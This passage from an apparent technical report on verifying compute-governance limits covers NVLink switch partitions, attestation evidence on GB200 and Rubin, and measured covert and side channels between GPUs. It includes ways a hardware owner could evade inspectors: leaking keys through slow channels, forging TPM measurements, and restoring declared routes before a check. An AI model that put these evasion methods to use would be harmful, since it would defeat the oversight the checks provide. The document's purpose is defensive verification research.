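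The owner can still use whatever the encryption leaves visible. Software on GPU 1 can encode a message in the size or timing of its packets, and a cooperating switch can decode it. NVBleed found that packets on the first two generations of NVLink carried between 32 and 256 bytes of data, in steps of 32, so the choice among eight sizes can convey three bits per packet. If all eight sizes were equally common and headers took up no space, a 50 GB/s link would carry about 350 million packets a second, enough to send hidden data at roughly 130 MB/s.

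This is an upper estimate for a packet format that may have changed, and it covers only the trip from GPU 1 to the switch. GPU 9 would still reject any packet the switch forged, so the switch would have to signal to it by delaying or reordering legitimate packets from GPU 9's own group, which would probably be much slower. Fixed-size packets would remove the signal in packet sizes but not in timing.

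### Measured covert and side channels

Researchers have measured several hidden channels between GPUs. In a covert channel, two programs cooperate to exchange data in a way the system was not meant to allow. In a side channel, one program gets information about another without its cooperation.

*Spy in the GPU-box* (Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues, 2022) sent data between programs through one GPU's cache, a small fast memory that another GPU could reach over NVLink. The receiving program timed its own memory accesses to tell whether the sender had displaced its data. *Beyond the Bridge* (Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues, 2024) used congestion instead. The sender made a link busy or left it idle, and the receiver timed its own transfers, which took 68,368 clock cycles on a busy link and 28,356 on an idle one. *NVBleed*, from the same group, reached a higher data rate and also tried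 using NVIDIA's traffic counters.

The table also shows how long each channel would take to send a 256-bit encryption key and to send the 140 GB of weights in a 70-billion-parameter model. These times exclude error correction, which would reduce the useful speed of NVBleed's faster channel by about a quarter.

| Study | Carrier of the signal | Rate | Error rate | Time for a key | Time for 140 GB |
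|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutta and colleagues | cache on another GPU | 3.95 MB/s | 1.3% | 8 microseconds | 10 hours |
| NVBleed | NVLink congestion | 70.59 kb/s | 4.78% | 4 milliseconds | 6 months |
| Zhang and colleagues | NVLink congestion | 45.5 kb/s | 3.22% | 6 milliseconds | 9 months |
| NVBleed | NVLink traffic counters | 1.88 kb/s | 7.5% | 0.14 seconds | 19 years |
| Song and colleagues | shared CPU memory | 20 bit/s | near zero | 13 seconds | 1,800 years |

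These channels are too slow for normal training across separate groups. In the Llama example, each GPU puts 4.4 GB into the gradient exchange at every step. Sending that much data would take 19 minutes over the fastest channel and almost six days over NVBleed's. But even the slowest channel could leak a key within seconds. With that key, an outside GPU could decrypt traffic that a compromised switch delivered at 50 GB/s. This is a strong reason to keep keys out of the owner's software.

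The NVLink measurements come from P100 and V100 GPUs, which are several generations old, and the test machines linked GPUs without switches. NVBleed left switches for future work. The two programs in its tests competed for the same link, whereas each GPU in an NVL72 rack has its own links to the switches. Two groups of GPUs that never send data to the same GPU would share a switch chip but not a port, so they might cause each other little delay. But a compromised switch could create the delays deliberately. The cache channel requires access to the other GPU's memory, which end-to-end keys would deny to a GPU outside the group.

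Blocking every signal on NVLink would still leave other routes between GPUs. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao et al., 2026) describes sending data between GPUs that had no NVLink connection. Both GPUs used memory attached to the same CPU, and one could detect when the other was writing to many different parts of that memory. Using separate memory controllers nearly eliminated the signal. The tests used GPUs on ordinary PCIe servers, so the result may not carry over to NVL72 racks, where GPUs connect to the CPU through NVLink-C2C.

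Side channels can reveal a lot without the target's cooperation. Song and colleagues ranked a language model's answers by length almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.99) and could often tell whether the model had refused a request. However, their method needed sustained traffic from the GPU to the CPU's memory, and it failed on about a third of new test runs. NVBleed identified which of 50 animated characters another customer's virtual machine was rendering, scoring about 88% on a measure that combines missed and false identifications. The attacker's and customer's virtual machines used different GPUs and did not communicate with each other.

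NVIDIA blocks one source of this information, the GPU's performance counters. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the counters are off in full confidential mode but available in a separate developer mode, which an inspector would have to forbid. Removing the counters is only a partial defence, because NVBleed still identified characters within a single virtual machine with a score of over 83% when it relied on timing alone. Blocking precise clocks would make timing harder, but legitimate programs need those clocks, and an attacker can build a substitute.

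An inspector could use the same leakage to watch the owner. NVBleed distinguished 18 applications, including ten neural networks in training, by their NVLink traffic. Its best scores with timing and counters combined were about 98% on two GPUs and 85 to 91% on eight. A guard without keys might recognise large-scale training from the traffic it counts. But NVBleed tested undisguised programs, and an owner who knew about the guard could add dummy traffic or change the pattern of exchanges.

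## What can be verified about the switches and their configuration

An inspector who relies on NVLink switches to keep groups of GPUs apart needs to know what firmware the switches run and which routes they use. NVIDIA provides signed evidence about the firmware, but an outsider mostly has to trust what the operator reports about the routes.

### How the control software sets up the fabric

Two programs prepare an eight-GPU Blackwell server before any workload starts. According to NVIDIA's Fabric Manager guide (2025), the NVLink Subnet Manager fills in the switches' routing tables. The Fabric Manager sets up routing on the GPUs and creates partitions, the groups of GPUs that may exchange data over NVLink. On Hopper and earlier generations, the Fabric Manager did the work of both programs.

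The host reaches the switches through a ConnectX-7 network chip on the GPU board. Software on the host can use this chip to set routes, read traffic counters and reset a switch, so whoever controls the host also controls the fabric.

The control software for an NVL72 rack, which has no single host, runs on the CPU of one switch tray, the leader. NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management* gives the steps for splitting a rack into two partitions of 36 GPUs. The administrator logs in to the leader tray, deletes the default partition, creates two empty ones and adds the GPUs one at a time. This takes 75 commands, and nobody outside the data centre has to approve any of them.

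The default partition joins all 72 GPUs. NVIDIA's partition guide for the GB200 (2025) describes a setting that turns this partition off, so that no GPU can share memory over NVLink until someone creates a partition. A governed rack could start in that state, but the administrator controls the setting.

### What a partition guarantees

NVIDIA defines a partition as a subset of GPUs in a "hardware isolation boundary". Each GPU belongs to only one partition at a time, and partitions do not share NVLink links. Routing and address settings on the GPUs confine memory access to the partition.

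The control software writes these settings, so the hardware enforces whatever boundary the administrator chooses. The boundary covers only NVLink, and NVIDIA warns that partitions do not isolate other networks or storage. Two groups could still exchange data through either.

A partition's definition can list its GPUs by a number assigned at the factory or by their position in the rack. If it lists positions, a technician who swaps a compute tray changes which GPUs are in the partition without changing the definition. An inspector should therefore require factory numbers.

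In driver release notes from January 2026, NVIDIA (2026) introduced two modes for moving GPUs between partitions. In multi-tenancy mode, the default, a GPU needs a reset after the move. In trusted mode, it can start work in the new partition without a reset. "Trusted" presumably means the administrator trusts the users, because the mode removes a safeguard between them.

Trusted mode could make it easier to get around a limit on group size by regrouping GPUs every hour, because without a reset, a GPU might carry one group's results to the next in its own memory. The administrator chooses the mode in the Fabric Manager's configuration, so an inspector would also need evidence of that setting.

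The partition number that a GPU reports is weak evidence of its actual partition. In NVIDIA's example, after the administrator split the rack, many GPUs still reported the deleted default partition until they were reset.

The wiring limits how many GPUs any routing table can connect. NVIDIA does not support NVLink connections between the boards of eight-GPU Hopper or Blackwell servers, so false routes in such a server can join at most eight GPUs. If the rules allow groups of eight, the inspector only has to confirm that nobody has added other NVLink connections. In an NVL72 rack, false routes can join all 72 GPUs.

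### Who attests the switches on Hopper and Blackwell

In Hopper's Protected PCIe mode, the customer's confidential virtual machine controls the switches, and NVIDIA includes the switches' configuration in attestation. The Fabric Manager presumably also runs inside the virtual machine. If so, the customer sets the routes and does not need the operator to prove them.

This arrangement suits a customer who distrusts the operator, but it does not stop a customer from skipping the check. According to NVIDIA, users can manually mark a GPU as ready for work instead of leaving this to the attestation software.

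On eight-GPU Blackwell servers, the operator's host keeps control of the switches so that several customers can share them, but each customer then depends on control software that someone else runs.

NVIDIA's guide requires that "trusted software" control the switches when virtual machines share them. The guide covers ordinary cloud computing, where customers trust the operator, unlike in confidential computing.

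### Two customers on one B300 server

Yin and Wang tested the Blackwell arrangement on a B300 server, whose eight GPUs connect through two switches. The Fabric Manager offered 15 partitions: one with all eight GPUs, two with four GPUs each, four with two each and eight with one each. Activating or deactivating a partition took 10 to 20 seconds.

When two confidential virtual machines ran at once, each could see only its own two GPUs, and neither could see the network chips that manage the switches. Both machines reported that confidential computing was on and the fabric was healthy. In an earlier run, two virtual machines with four GPUs each started together, and all eight GPUs passed attestation.

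The results show that the separation works when the operator configures it correctly. Yin and Wang checked what each customer could see, but do not report trying to break the separation by changing routes. They ran no GPU workloads on the four-GPU partitions, and a bug that made the host's Fabric Manager keep outdated information prevented them from testing workloads on all eight GPUs. They did not test collective operations such as all-reduce on partitions of any size.

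A customer can attest its CPU and GPUs and look up the health and layout of the NVLink connections, but cannot verify the Fabric Manager program, its configuration or the switches' routing tables. Yin and Wang conclude that the customer still has to trust the host's control software, which is not the case with a single GPU connected over PCIe.

### What false routes could do

The consequences of this gap depend on how the GPUs encrypt their traffic and on who needs protection.

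| NVLink traffic | Risk to a customer who distrusts the operator | Risk to an inspector who limits group size |
|---|---|---|
| End to end, with keys the owner cannot read | outages, delays and exposed traffic patterns | the same, but the limit holds |
| End to end, with keys the owner can read | the same, if the owner is the customer | the owner can add GPUs and route data to them |
| Hop by hop or plaintext | another GPU can receive readable data | false routes can join separate groups |

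Blackwell's switches probably forward ciphertext without keys. If so, false routes on a B300 server mainly threaten availability and metadata. The bug Yin and Wang encountered is a mild example of an availability failure, since outdated information in the operator's software was enough to block a workload. The operator can already read traffic counters from the switches, so it would learn little more about the customer's traffic patterns from false routes.

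False routes could also deliver ciphertext to a GPU that the operator controls. The operator could store the data and decrypt it later if the keys leaked. Customers therefore have a reason to want evidence about routes even with end-to-end encryption, though the operator could also collect the ciphertext by tapping the links.

The gap matters most to an inspector in Blackwell's NVL72 racks, which probably carry NVLink data in plaintext. If the rules divide such a rack into smaller groups, the partition is the only barrier between them, and the owner's administrator can remove it with a few commands. Treating all 72 GPUs as one group would avoid the problem.

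### What a GB200 switch tray can prove

The switch trays in a GB200 rack produce their own signed evidence. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* lists the components that each tray measures.

| Part of the switch tray | In NVIDIA's list of signed measurements? |
|---|---|
| Firmware of the two switch chips | yes |
| Firmware of the tray's management controller | yes |
| Configuration of its programmable logic chip | yes |
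| Startup firmware and settings of its CPU | yes |
| Bootloaders of NVOS, the tray's operating system | yes |
| Fabric Manager program | no |
| Partitions and routing tables | no |

Security chips called roots of trust measure the firmware of the other components. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard security chip attached to the tray's CPU, records how the CPU started. Each chip signs its own report, so a full check of the rack would need six reports from each of the nine trays, or 54 in total.

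This evidence would reveal modified switch firmware, but not that an administrator had connected two groups with ordinary commands. It may also not show whether the owner has installed NVIDIA's August 2026 security update for NVOS, because the list covers the bootloaders but not the rest of the operating system.

The two switch chips in a tray share one set of approved measurements. According to NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements*, both chips should run the same firmware except briefly during an update. An inspector can therefore treat a lasting difference between them as suspicious.

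Only someone with a login to the tray can request the reports, so a customer who rents part of the rack may not be able to get them. An inspector could ask the owner to forward them, because the owner cannot alter a signed report. The inspector must supply a fresh random number for each report, although the number is optional in one of the two ways to request a report.

A fresh report still does not prove where the tray is. The owner could forward the inspector's request to an unmodified tray in another building while a modified one connects the GPUs. To prevent this, inspectors could record each tray's public keys at installation and seal the tray in place.

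### What Rubin adds

The Rubin generation's NVLink 6 switch chip supports attestation itself. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists it among the chips that respond to requests through SPDM, a standard protocol for obtaining signed measurements from a device. On the GB200, by contrast, a separate root of trust measures the firmware in storage next to the switch. The SPDM listing suggests that the signing key is inside the Rubin switch chip. If so, an attacker could not pass the check by replacing the switch and leaving the root of trust in place.

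According to NVIDIA's *NVLink6 ASIC Measurements*, the signed values include the firmware version, a hash of the firmware and a hash of the platform's firmware configuration. NVIDIA publishes approved values for all three. It could not publish approved values for a routing table, because each operator divides its racks differently. An inspector would need to compare the routes with the partitions the owner has declared.

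Rubin's switch chip supports attestation, but that doesn't show whether the switches decrypt data. A switch that holds keys would need attestation. However, NVIDIA offers the same feature on network cards, so it may be standard across the company's networking products.

NVIDIA certifies the devices and supplies the approved values, so anyone who relies on this evidence has to trust NVIDIA not to approve firmware with a hidden weakness. A cloud customer already depends on NVIDIA in many ways, but a state checking a rival's data centre may not accept having to trust the company.

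### Ways to close the gap

Yin and Wang suggest moving the Fabric Manager into a virtual machine that can attest to its contents. NVIDIA already recommends running the Fabric Manager in a separate "Service VM" when customers share switches, and OpenNebula, a cloud management platform, supports this setup. If the Service VM were also a confidential virtual machine, the CPU could sign a measurement of the Fabric Manager program and its starting configuration.

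That measurement would not include partitions that the operator creates later, so the approved program would have to block forbidden partitions or keep a signed record of every change. The switches would also have to reject commands from any other program, or the operator could start a second, modified Fabric Manager on the host and overwrite the routes.

In an NVL72 rack, this remedy would have to differ because the control software runs on a switch tray. According to NVIDIA's *Cluster Management*, that software is part of the NVOS image. If the TPM measured the whole image, an inspector could check the Fabric Manager program along with the rest of the operating system, but the partitions would still need separate evidence.

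Yin and Wang also propose signing the routing state. The switch chip should sign it, because a dishonest Fabric Manager could sign one set of routes and install another. The size of the signed data should not be an obstacle. A switch chip needs 72 × 72 = 5,184 yes-or-no entries, or 648 bytes, to record which of its 72 ports may send to which others. All 18 chips together need less than 12 KB, though real routing tables contain more.

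A signed table proves only what the routes were at one moment. At the speed Yin and Wang measured, an owner who expected a check could restore the declared partitions in under a minute. A counter in the switch chip could reveal this if it increased with every change to the table and nobody could reset it. If two signed reports showed the same count, the routes could not have changed between them.

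Their third proposal is device interface attestation, modelled on TDISP, the PCIe standard for connecting devices to confidential virtual machines. Under TDISP, the virtual machine checks a device's signed configuration and locks it before sending any secrets, and a later change to the locked settings breaks the connection. A switch could lock its routes in the same way. But several customers share the switch, so each partition would need its own lock. Otherwise, rearranging one customer's GPUs would disconnect the others.

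TDISP lets the customer's virtual machine accept or reject a configuration. In a governed rack, the switch would instead need to let the inspector or a guard processor lock its configuration, and NVIDIA has announced no such feature.

### When the owner has the hardware

All these remedies depend on private keys in chips that the owner possesses. Researchers have recently extracted attestation keys from server processors by tapping the connection between the processor and its memory.

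These attacks would undermine an attestable Fabric Manager in particular. The evidence that the right program is running would come from a CPU in the owner's building, and an owner who extracted that CPU's key could forge that evidence.

The owner of a switch tray may be able to get its TPM to sign false measurements without extracting the TPM's key. NVIDIA's *TPM Measurements* describes the TPM as a separate chip that receives measurements from the tray's firmware during startup. If the owner can control the wires to that chip, they might be able to send it the measurements of approved software, which it would then sign. A root of trust inside the switch chip has no such exposed wires, so it should be harder to send it false measurements.

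One modified switch chip can join all the groups in an NVL72 rack, so the owner has to forge evidence for only one of the rack's nine switch trays. Inspectors who rely on switch attestation would therefore have to put every tray in a secure enclosure.

Guard processors at the GPUs could also test the routes directly, without a signature from the switch. In a rack with two groups of 36 GPUs, the guards would try to send data between each of the 1,296 pairs of GPUs in different groups, through each of the 18 switch chips. At one millisecond per attempt, the 23,328 attempts would take about 23 seconds.

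The guards would have to repeat the test at unpredictable times, since an owner who expected a test could restore the declared routes beforehand. The test packets would also have to look like ordinary traffic, or a modified switch could recognise and drop them. Even then, the test could miss a switch that opens the forbidden route only for packets carrying a secret signal.
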